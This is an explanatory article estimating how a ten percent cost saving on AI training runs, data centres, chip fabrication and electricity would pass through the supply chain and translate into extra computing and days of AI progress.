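# How a Ten Percent Cost Saving in Large AI Projects Would Feed Back into AI Progress

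## What a ten percent saving means and where it can go

Progress in artificial intelligence now depends on a few kinds of large, very expensive project: training runs for frontier models (the most capable of their time), AI data centres, chip factories, and the power supply for any of these. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make a new model through a training run, a long computation in which many thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal settings using a huge body of examples. Chip factories supply the chips, data centres house them, and power stations and grid connections keep them running. A ten percent saving on one of these projects can free anything from tens of millions to several billion dollars.

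Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are expected to make more than $720 billion in capital investments in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years before (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). That total is large enough to show up in national accounts, and a tenth of it is more than $72 billion. Whether a saving of that size improves the next generation of models, and whether the benefit carries over to the generation after, depends on what kind of saving it is, who receives it and what they do with it.

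### From chip factory to model and back

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its chips. In July 2026, TSMC pledged another $100 billion for its Arizona complex, bringing the total to $265 billion (Deng, 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*). *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the new money pays for at least four more chip plants and for packaging facilities, which assemble finished chips. That works out to somewhat less than $25 billion a plant.

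An AI data centre is a warehouse full of these chips, with the cooling and electrical equipment they need. People in the industry measure its size in power. A one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The most expensive site in the database at the time, Microsoft's Fairwater, was on course to cost more than $100 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so nearly all the money is spent before the first model runs.

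Single training runs cost much less than the buildings that house them. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data to July 2026, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. But that covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs and the rest on experiments, generating training data, and other research. So a generation, meaning one round of building and releasing a frontier model, costs on the order of billions of dollars, even where no single run costs that much.

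Data centres also run the finished models for paying customers, and this revenue helps to pay for the next generation of models. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI reports that this expense came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. The models also help with the research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares, describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan.

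### What ten percent buys

If a price falls by ten percent, the same money buys 11.1 percent more, because you divide the budget by the new price. For example, $100 buys 100 chips at $1 each, but 100 ÷ 0.9 = 111.1 chips at 90 cents. If the price falls by a fraction *s*, a fixed budget buys 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much. A five percent cut gives 5.3 percent more, a twenty percent cut gives 25 percent more, and halving the price doubles the quantity. With a ten percent cut, the $38 billion that used to buy one gigawatt of data centre capacity would buy 1.11 gigawatts.

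A developer can get the same gain without any change in prices by finding a training method that needs ten percent less computing for the same result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing required for a given level of capability, so such a method raises it by 11.1 percent. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so an 11.1 percent rise in either factor raises effective compute by 11.1 percent.

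A ten percent saving is small by the standards of the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that frontier developers regularly find improvements that multiply the value of their computing, and that the small, frequent ones multiply it by about 1.2. That is equivalent to a cost cut of nearly 17 percent.

The two routes differ in how fast they spread. Carl Shulman, a researcher then advising the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this point in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. A better chip design helps only chips made afterwards, while better software can be installed right away on every chip already in use. Likewise, a cheaper way to build data centres saves money only on those not yet built.

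Whether the saving compounds depends more on how often it recurs than on any of these factors. Suppose a developer spends the same amount on every generation, and ignore for now anything the extra computing earns or discovers. A one-off saving, such as a bargain on a single site, buys 11.1 percent more computing for one generation. A permanent price cut, perhaps from a cooling design that every later builder copies, buys 11.1 percent more in every generation. If the price falls by a further ten percent each generation, the advantage grows each time.

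| Generation | Extra computing from a one-off saving | From a permanent price cut | From a cut repeated every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 11.1% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 11.1% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 0 | 11.1% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 11.1% | 69.4% |

The zeros slightly understate the effect of a one-off saving, since chips bought with it keep working for several years. A permanent cut keeps the developer ahead by a constant margin, but after the initial jump, computing grows no faster than it would have without the cut. Only the repeated cut raises the rate of growth, and after seven rounds the same budget buys slightly more than twice as much computing.

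However, that growth is just multiplication, and it would happen even in an industry whose product played no part in its own production. To show that AI progress feeds back into itself, one has to show that the first saving helped cause the later ones.

### Four uses for the money

If the price of computing falls by ten percent, a developer with $1 billion to spend on it can buy what it had planned for $900 million and keep $100 million as profit, in which case its next model is no better than it would have been. It can instead spend the full $1 billion and train a larger model with 11.1 percent more computing. It can also raise its budget to $1.1 billion, which buys 22 percent more computing than it had planned. Or it can lower its own prices to win customers. Real companies will combine these options.

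A lower cost can lead investors to spend more, because it makes more projects worth funding. Investors fund a project if they expect it to return more than some minimum, called the hurdle rate. A lower cost raises the expected return, so a few projects that had fallen just short now qualify. This matters in AI because developers depend heavily on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes plans at the largest labs for infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

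The effect of lower prices depends instead on how customers respond. If a developer cuts its price by ten percent, customers must buy at least 11.1 percent more to keep its revenue from falling, by the same arithmetic as before. When a resource becomes cheaper or more efficient to use, economists call the extra use that follows rebound.

In his essay, Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend "more, not less" on it, limited only by what they can afford. He said the gains go entirely into smarter models because a more intelligent system is worth so much. As the head of an AI company, Amodei sees the budgets, but he also has an interest in investors believing this claim, and he made it just after a cheap Chinese model had helped to cut Nvidia's share price by about 17 percent. He also reported a large gain to customers in the same essay, noting that Claude 3.5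 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. His claim that the gains go "entirely" into smarter models can therefore be right only about training budgets, if it is right at all.

All four uses assume that the saving has reached the developer. If TSMC builds a factory for ten percent less, it can keep some of the money before passing on the rest, and so can Nvidia and then the owner of the data centre. Pass-through is the share of a supplier's saving that reaches the buyer as a lower price, and it may be well below 100 percent at each link. A developer can shorten the chain by owning more of it. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres, and it would then keep any saving it made in building them. Even a saving that is fully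 passed on lowers the total bill only in proportion to the item's share of it, so ten percent off electricity reduces the cost of a model by much less than ten percent.

### How large a push matters

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a one percent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If ten percent more buses on a city line bring in six percent more passengers, the elasticity of passengers with respect to buses is 0.6. In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes a later input. The bus line has such a loop if the company spends its fares on buses. Six percent more passengers then pay for six percent more buses, which bring in 3.6 percent more passengers, and so on in shrinking steps until the company runs about 25 percent more buses than at the start, including the original ten percent. If the elasticity were above one, each step would be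 larger than the last. When a loop has several links, the product of their elasticities is the loop strength, which determines whether successive increases shrink or grow.

AI has a loop of this kind, in which revenue from one model funds the next. In Patel's round-number illustration, a model costs $100 million to train and earns $500 million, which leaves $400 million for the next run, and that one earns $4 billion. If a ten percent saving applies only to the first run, that run costs $90 million and leaves $410 million, so the next run gets 2.5 percent more money. If the price cut is permanent, the $410 million also buys more, and the next run gets 13.9 percent more computing. Most of that second gain comes from the lower price rather than the cash carried over, because revenue in this example is so much larger than cost. These figures leave out any extra revenue that a better first model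 might earn.

Another loop runs through research, where better models help people find the improvements that produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have such loops and that AI has had them for a long time, so we can conclude little from their existence alone. A self-sustaining acceleration would be new. They define this as AI systems being enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

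The size of the boost matters, as Shulman illustrated to Patel with the example of Xerox. Its fax machines might raise office productivity by 0.1 percent, including in Xerox's own office. That is a feedback loop in principle, but it won't cause explosive growth. For AI, Shulman said to watch for the point when it contributes about as much to research as people do, making researchers 50 or 100 percent more productive. Software progress that had been doubling effective compute every eight months might then double it every four, and the better models would give research a larger boost the next time.

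If progress speeds up in proportion to productivity, as Shulman's figures imply, a 0.1 percent productivity boost, like the fax machine's, shortens an eight-month doubling time by about six hours. A ten percent boost shortens it by about three weeks, and a doubling of productivity shortens it by four months. Three weeks is not negligible, but it is much closer to six hours than to four months.

A ten percent cost saving makes computing cheaper but doesn't make researchers more productive. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in its inputs, weighted by what developers spend on each. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If the same share applies to research and computing makes up the rest, 11.1 percent more computing with the same staff means about 7.4 percent more research effort.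 If the developer instead puts the whole saving into a larger final training run, research effort does not rise until the new model is good enough to help with the work.

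## How much each saving is worth, and who keeps it

The value of a saving on one item depends on that item's share of the total cost, which has to come from a cost breakdown. For data centres, a good starting point is the model Epoch AI published in May 2026, which is the source of the $38 billion figure given earlier.

### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

The model represents a typical site owned by a large American cloud company. Its servers can draw one gigawatt in total, and all are Nvidia GB200 NVL72s, cabinets that each hold 72 linked AI chips. The site takes all its electricity from the grid.

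Servers wear out much sooner than buildings, so adding up the purchase prices would understate what servers cost. Epoch AI turns each purchase into a yearly cost by multiplying its price by a capital recovery factor. The factor is the yearly payment, fixed like a mortgage payment, that repays each dollar of the price over the item's life and provides the return lenders and shareholders expect. If that return is *r* and the item lasts *n* years, the factor is *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ). At ten percent over five years, the factor is 0.264, so a $100,000 server costs about $26,400 a year. Epoch AI's own inputs give 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, so a dollar spent on servers adds nearly twice as much to the yearly bill as a dollar spent on the building.

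The total cost of ownership is about $8.5 billion a year, including $0.9 billion of running costs. Servers make up 60 percent of the total, or $5.1 billion. The factors and totals also imply that roughly $24 billion of the up-front money goes to servers and networking, and roughly $14 billion to the building with its cooling, substation and cables. Spread over the building's longer life, that $14 billion comes to about $1.8 billion a year.

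Other estimates differ, partly because people count gigawatts differently. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the total drops to around $30 billion, because some of that power runs cooling and other equipment. The newer model also counts server power and allows about the same for the building, so nearly all of the $6 billion gap between its estimate and the $44 billion figure must come from hardware prices. The older figure is a typical value for a database of real sites, while the newer one is for a hypothetical site filled with one type of server.

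The brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article on its research. Nvidia's figure was $50–60 billion, which Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought was based on later, more expensive chips.

The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the servers last. In Epoch AI's model, it rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. The seven-year figure is 18 percent below the base case, a much larger reduction than a ten percent saving on any single item would bring. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. After that, the chip can still run finished models for customers,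 but it is of little help in training the next generation.

### Ten percent off each item

In Epoch AI's model, the servers run at 71 percent of full load on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to the electricity they use. One gigawatt of servers therefore needs about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year (1 gigawatt × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours). At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $590 million, or 7 percent of the total.

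| Item made ten percent cheaper | Share of yearly cost | Fall in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 60% | 6% |
| Nvidia's gross profit | about 29% | 2.9% |
| Building, cooling and grid connection | about 21% | 2.1% |
| Networking | about 8% | 0.8% |
| Electricity | 7% | 0.7% |
| Chip fabrication | 3–4% | 0.3–0.4% |

The rows for Nvidia's profit and for fabrication use Bernstein's shares of capital cost, which are almost the same as the shares of yearly cost. Both are part of the hardware price, so they overlap with the rows for servers and networking. The building and networking shares come from the rough split above and could be off by a percentage point or two. Maintenance, staff, land, tax and water make up the remaining 4 percent.

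Servers matter far more than anything else in the table. If they get ten percent cheaper, a fixed budget buys 6.4 percent more data centre, compared with 11.1 percent if everything gets ten percent cheaper. Free electricity would lower the bill by 7 percent, only slightly more than a ten percent saving on servers would. Bernstein estimates a higher power bill, $1.3 billion a year, because it assumes that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the site always runs at full power. Using that bill in Epoch AI's model only raises the value of a ten percent saving on electricity from 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

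Assuming a different server life changes how much each saving is worth, but not how the savings rank. A ten percent cut in server costs saves roughly 7 percent of the yearly cost if servers last three years and 5.4 percent if they last seven.

Savings on long-lived equipment reduce construction cost by a larger percentage than yearly cost. Bernstein puts generators and turbines at about 6 percent of capital cost, transformers at 5 percent and backup power units at 4 percent. Making all three ten percent cheaper would cut construction cost by 1.5 percent, but yearly cost by only about 0.8 percent if the equipment lasts as long as the building.

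The fabrication row is at the bottom even though chip factories are among the most expensive buildings in the world. Ten percent off TSMC's $265 billion Arizona complex would be $26.5 billion, but that saving would be spread over many years of chips, and AI is only one of the uses for advanced chips. The four leading American designers of AI chips took about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafers (the silicon discs that chips are printed on) in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The row's 0.3 to 0.4 percent is also the most that a cheaper factory could be worth to a data centre, because it assumes that everything the factory charges for falls by ten percent. A factory that costs ten percent less to build still has to pay for materials and staff.

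### What is inside the price of a chip

Memory now makes up most of the cost of making an AI chip. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. Packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, accounted for 15 percent, and the processor itself for 13 percent. These figures are uncertain. Memory's share would be 54 percent if memory cost as little as is plausible and everything else cost as much as is plausible, and 73 percent in the opposite case.

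Part of the rise comes from chips with more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its older H200.

Bernstein estimates that memory makers and foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) each receive 3 to 4 percent of a data centre's capital cost. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's component shares, which put memory at more than twice the cost of the processor and packaging together. If Epoch AI is right about those proportions and Bernstein is right about the foundries, memory is closer to 7 percent of a data centre's cost, and a ten percent saving on memory is worth as much as a ten percent saving on electricity.

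Together, these components cost a small fraction of what buyers pay. Live in the Future, a technology website, compared an Epoch AI estimate that the parts of an Nvidia B200 cost $5,700 to $7,300 with a selling price of about $35,000. The difference is about $28,500 a chip, or 81 percent of the price. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making what it sells, is a little lower. It was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, on revenue of $115.8 billion.

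Nvidia's profit is so large that cutting it by ten percent would save a data centre's owner seven to ten times as much as cutting fabrication costs by ten percent. One way to get at that profit is to use chips from a supplier with lower margins. Bernstein looked at data centres built around custom chips, whose sellers earn margins of around 50 percent. The Investing.com article gives the gain as about 19 percent, describing it in one place as a saving and in another as extra racks for the same money. Getting 19 percent more racks for the same money amounts to a saving of 16 percent per rack. Either saving is well above ten percent and doesn't depend on making anything more cheaply. Google already trains and runs its models on chips of its own design, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, cites a November 2026 report that Anthropic has a custom-chip team of 15 people.

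### A developer's own bill

A data centre is only one of a developer's costs, so each saving becomes a still smaller percentage of the total. That percentage is smallest when the saving applies only to the final training run. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese developers that had published accounts before selling shares, and found 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, and would be about 12 percent without that model's family. A ten percent saving on final runs would therefore free somewhere between 1 and 2.3 percent of a developer's research computing budget.

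Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported from OpenAI's audited accounts that the company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, out of total costs of $12.48 billion. Cutting the cost of the final training runs by ten percent would have saved about $50 million, or 0.4 percent of total costs.

The same accounts help in estimating how research spending was divided between computing and people. If OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing that year, as Epoch AI estimates, 36 percent of its research budget was left for staff and everything else. That is close to the older estimate, cited earlier, that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. The next year, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of that, or 55 percent, went to Microsoft,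 which rents computing to OpenAI. OpenAI also rents from other companies, so computing's full share was probably higher.

For three other developers, Epoch AI has split all costs, including the cost of running models for customers.

| Developer and period | Research computing | Running models for customers | Staff and everything else | Fall in total cost if all computing gets ten percent cheaper |
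|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% | 7.0% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 5.7% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 38% | 6.2% |

The Anthropic row is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's projections. Anthropic's filing to sell shares has since given firmer numbers for 2026, although it does not separate research from serving customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months, and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. That spending was 55 percent of total costs, which were about $34.5 billion. A 10 percent saving on computing would have been worth $1.9 billion, enough to turn the operating loss into a profit.

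Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A ten percent saving would be $5 billion, as much as OpenAI spent on all its research computing in 2024.

Staff pay matters here because cheaper computing doesn't reduce it. Staff cost about a third as much as research computing at MiniMax and about two fifths as much at Z.ai, counting employees who do no research. Much less is known about how frontier developers divide their research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues list the split among people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns in judging how much AI progress contributes to further AI progress, and they ask the companies to publish that split.

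These calculations hold everything else fixed, including the number of servers, how long they are kept, the experiments and the staff. Real companies would adjust to lower prices. An owner might replace servers sooner, and a developer might run more experiments and hire people to design them. Cost accounts only record what people paid at the old prices, so we can't use them to predict these responses or whether the seller will lower the price.

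### When a supplier's costs fall

Suppose wafers get ten percent cheaper for Nvidia. Take a B200 that sells for $35,000 and contains $6,500 worth of parts, the middle of the range above. If the processor accounts for 13 percent of the parts cost, as it does on average across the industry, it costs $845, and the saving is about $85 a chip. Even if Nvidia passed on all of it, the price would fall by about a quarter of one percent.

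Whether Nvidia passes on any of the saving depends mainly on whether it can get more chips made. If it can, cheaper wafers make each additional sale slightly more profitable, so Nvidia earns more by lowering the price a little and selling more chips. In the simplest textbook case, buyers take *a* − *bP* chips at price *P*, and each chip costs *c* to make. Profit is then (*P* − *c*)(*a* − *bP*), which is highest when *P* = *a*/(2*b*) + *c*/2. Cutting the cost by a dollar lowers the most profitable price by 50 cents, so pass-through is 50 percent and the buyer gets about $42 of the $85.

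If Nvidia has already sold every chip it can get, a lower price would bring no extra sales and would only reduce what it earns on each chip. Its best price therefore stays the same, and it keeps the whole $85. Pass-through would be close to 100 percent only if several rivals had the same cheap wafers and room to expand, because each could then win customers by undercutting the others.

The present market is much closer to the sold-out case. Epoch AI describes all three makers of high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out, and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Wafers were easier to get in 2024 and 2025, since AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. As long as memory limits production, cheaper wafers don't lead to more AI chips, and Nvidia has little reason to charge less. A saving that increased the memory supply would help buyers more, because Nvidia would have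 more chips to sell and might have to lower its price to sell them all.

A recent rise in memory costs offers a test of the reverse case. secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), shows that the company expects its gross margin to drop to 71–72 percent in the following quarter. Nvidia is therefore absorbing much of the increase at first, but it does not plan to do so for long. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. TMTPost's August 2026 report on Nvidia's earnings call says that the company expects higher prices and more profitable new products to bring the margin back to 72–73 percent.

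By a rough calculation, buyers would then pay for the whole cost increase. For every $100 of sales, a margin of 74.8 percent means costs of $25.20, and a margin of 71.5 percent means costs of $28.50. To earn a margin of 72.5 percent with those higher costs, Nvidia would have to charge $103.60. Its profit would then be $75.10, about the same as the $74.80 it started with. This probably overestimates the buyers' share, since the new products are supposed to provide some of the recovery in margin, though a further rise in memory prices would have the opposite effect.

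To raise its prices in this way while sold out, Nvidia must have been charging less than buyers would pay for its limited supply. Otherwise, the higher costs would have come out of its profit. This fits with Epoch AI's observation that the leaders of most big AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get, which would not happen if the price were high enough to balance supply and demand. This is bad news for buyers hoping to share in a saving, because a company that could already charge more has no need to cut its price when its costs fall. Still, the episode involves one company and a cost increase, and Nvidia might treat a decrease differently, for example to keep customers from moving to custom chips.

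Buyers keep more of the saving over longer periods. Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100, but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Nvidia has to persuade customers to replace chips that still work, so it can't keep all the benefit of a better design.

The question of who keeps the saving comes up again at every later link. Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 times its computing expense to 1.72 times between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Sacra says that Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Owners who can rent out capacity at such prices do not need to share a saving on construction. Long contracts can also delay any benefit to buyers. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of supplies, according to secwatch.observer, and Anthropic to about $895 billion of purchases and leases,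 half of it before 2031. Where those agreements fix the price, later savings stay with the supplier until the contract ends.

Developers are suppliers too, and they may also keep the savings they receive. Gartner, a research firm, warns that AI providers are unlikely to pass on their savings in full, even if the cost of running models falls by 90 percent (Fortune, 2026). Any savings a developer keeps would leave it with more money for its next model.

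When each company in the supply chain keeps part of a saving, the losses multiply. A ten percent saving on chip fabrication is worth about 0.35 percent of the cost of a data centre. If Nvidia passes on half of that saving and the data centre's owner passes on half of what it receives, the developer's computing gets about 0.09 percent cheaper. This would have saved Anthropic around $16 million on its computing bill for the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic's own engineers had instead found a way to do the same work with ten percent less computing, the gain would have been $1.9 billion, without any supplier having to lower a price. Much of that gain would have been spare capacity on chips Anthropic was already paying for, which it could have used immediately for more research.

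## What the saving adds to the next model

If a ten percent saving reaches the developer in full, the same budget buys 11.1 percent more computing. Two kinds of fitted trend help estimate how much this improves a model: curves that relate a model's error to the computing used to train it, and yearly growth rates for computing and algorithmic efficiency.

### A slightly lower error

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Their loss measures how badly they do this on text they haven't seen, and it falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as training computing rises:

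*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing used in training and *k* is a constant. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as *C* grows.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 and an *E* of 1.9 from small-scale experiments. With that exponent, multiplying computing by 1.111 multiplies the removable part of the loss by 1.111^(−0.093), or 0.990. If a model had a loss of 2.90, of which 1.00 was removable, its loss would fall to 2.89. Other teams have found exponents from 0.092 to 0.154, partly because they used different training text. Even at 0.154, the removable part falls by only 1.6 percent.

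Halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much computing at the lower exponent and 90 times as much at the higher one. By comparison, 11.1 percent more is very little. But it is hard to tell from a loss figure what a model can do, so it helps to express the saving in other units.

### From computing to days

One such unit is time. If computing grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it has grown by *g*^*t*. The time it takes to grow by 11.1 percent is therefore

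*t* = ln(1.111) ÷ ln(*g*)

The top of this fraction is 0.105. For a different saving *s*, replace 1.111 with 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The natural logarithm of 3.3 is 1.194, so the saving is equivalent to 0.088 years of that growth, or 32 days. Most estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 3 to 10 times a year. The saving is equivalent to 35 days of algorithmic progress at the lower rate and 17 days at the higher rate.

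The number of chips and the efficiency with which they are used have both been growing, so effective compute grows by the product of the two rates. With 3.3 times as many chips and a threefold gain in efficiency each year, effective compute grows 9.9-fold a year, and the saving is equivalent to 17 days of that growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reaches nearly the same rate by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding the result down to 10.

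Those days can be converted into a gain in ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had recently been rising by about 14 points a year, so 17 days is worth roughly 0.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues give a way to check this. They compared models that used different amounts of computing and found that the score rose by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.105 gives about 0.7 points.

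For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the three best models on the index in September 2026 were GPT-6 Astra (166 points), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162). The saving would have closed about a third of the two-point gap between first and second place.

These figures assume that the developer's whole computing bill falls by ten percent. Given the cost shares worked out earlier, a ten percent saving on servers alone cuts a data centre's yearly cost by 6 percent, which is worth 10 days or 0.4 points. The same saving on electricity is worth about one day, and on chip fabrication about half a day, even if every supplier passes on the whole saving.

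The 17 days are also only a way to express the size of the gain. A developer with 11.1 percent more computing will probably release a slightly better model on the planned date rather than release its model 17 days sooner.

### Which growth rate to use

The most questionable assumption is that the world's stock of AI chips is a proxy for the computing used in training. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates the stock by working out chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage, then converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The total therefore includes chips awaiting installation and chips used to recommend videos. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

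Training runs have grown faster than the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses 5. At that rate, the saving equals 24 days of growth in computing, or 14 days if efficiency also triples each year. However, developers have disclosed little about their largest runs since early 2025.

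The stock of computing capacity has been growing more slowly recently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 2.6 times in a year. Sales of new capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If the stock grows 2.6 times a year, the saving is worth 40 days of chip growth. With efficiency included, it is worth 19 days and 0.7 index points.

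| What is growing | Growth per year | What the saving is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3–1.5× | 147–95 days |
| AI chip stock, latest year | 2.6× | 40 days |
| AI chip stock, since 2022 | 3.3× | 32 days |
| Frontier training computing | 5× | 24 days |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3–10× | 35–17 days |
| Chip stock since 2022, with threefold efficiency growth | 9.9× | 17 days |
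| Latest chip stock, with threefold efficiency growth | 7.8× | 19 days |
| Training computing, with tenfold efficiency growth | 50× | 10 days |

The first row is the slowest because chips improve much more slowly than spending on them rises. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, while *From AGI to ASI* uses a factor of 1.5 a year, based on six decades of computing hardware. A ten percent cut in the price of computing is therefore worth three to five months of progress in chip design, but less than three weeks of progress in the field as a whole.

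The same saving is worth more time when computing grows more slowly, and the leading developers' growth may slow. OpenAI's computing grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI computing, and their computing quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. After that, their computing could grow little faster than the chip supply. If that supply were still tripling each year, a ten percent saving would be worth 35 days of growth in their computing, up from 28 days when their computing was quadrupling.

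### Why efficiency estimates disagree

Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the release dates, benchmark scores and training compute of released models, though they often have to guess the compute. Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes two main methods. The simpler one tracks how the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. The other fits an equation to all the models at once, predicting performance from compute and release date, and counts the effect of the date as progress in efficiency.

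The simpler method can be very inaccurate when it is based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. The statistical method's weakness is that it tends to assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have made one of Ho's estimates of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

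That 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues was a factor of 3 a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. In their 2025 follow-up, they found a factor of 6 a year by their main method and 20 by another. Ho's best guess is now a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, so a ten percent saving could be worth between 10 and 55 days of efficiency progress.

These figures mostly describe training. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that finished models become about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He pooled one estimate of that rate with three from training.

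Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models, and Ho thinks that much of the measured gain comes from this better data. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the training computing. The usual count leaves out the computing used to train BERT, so DistilBERT looks more than 30 times as efficient. A developer at the frontier has no larger model to copy, so it can't expect the same gain.

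A second complication is that some improvements help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without well-known improvements. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

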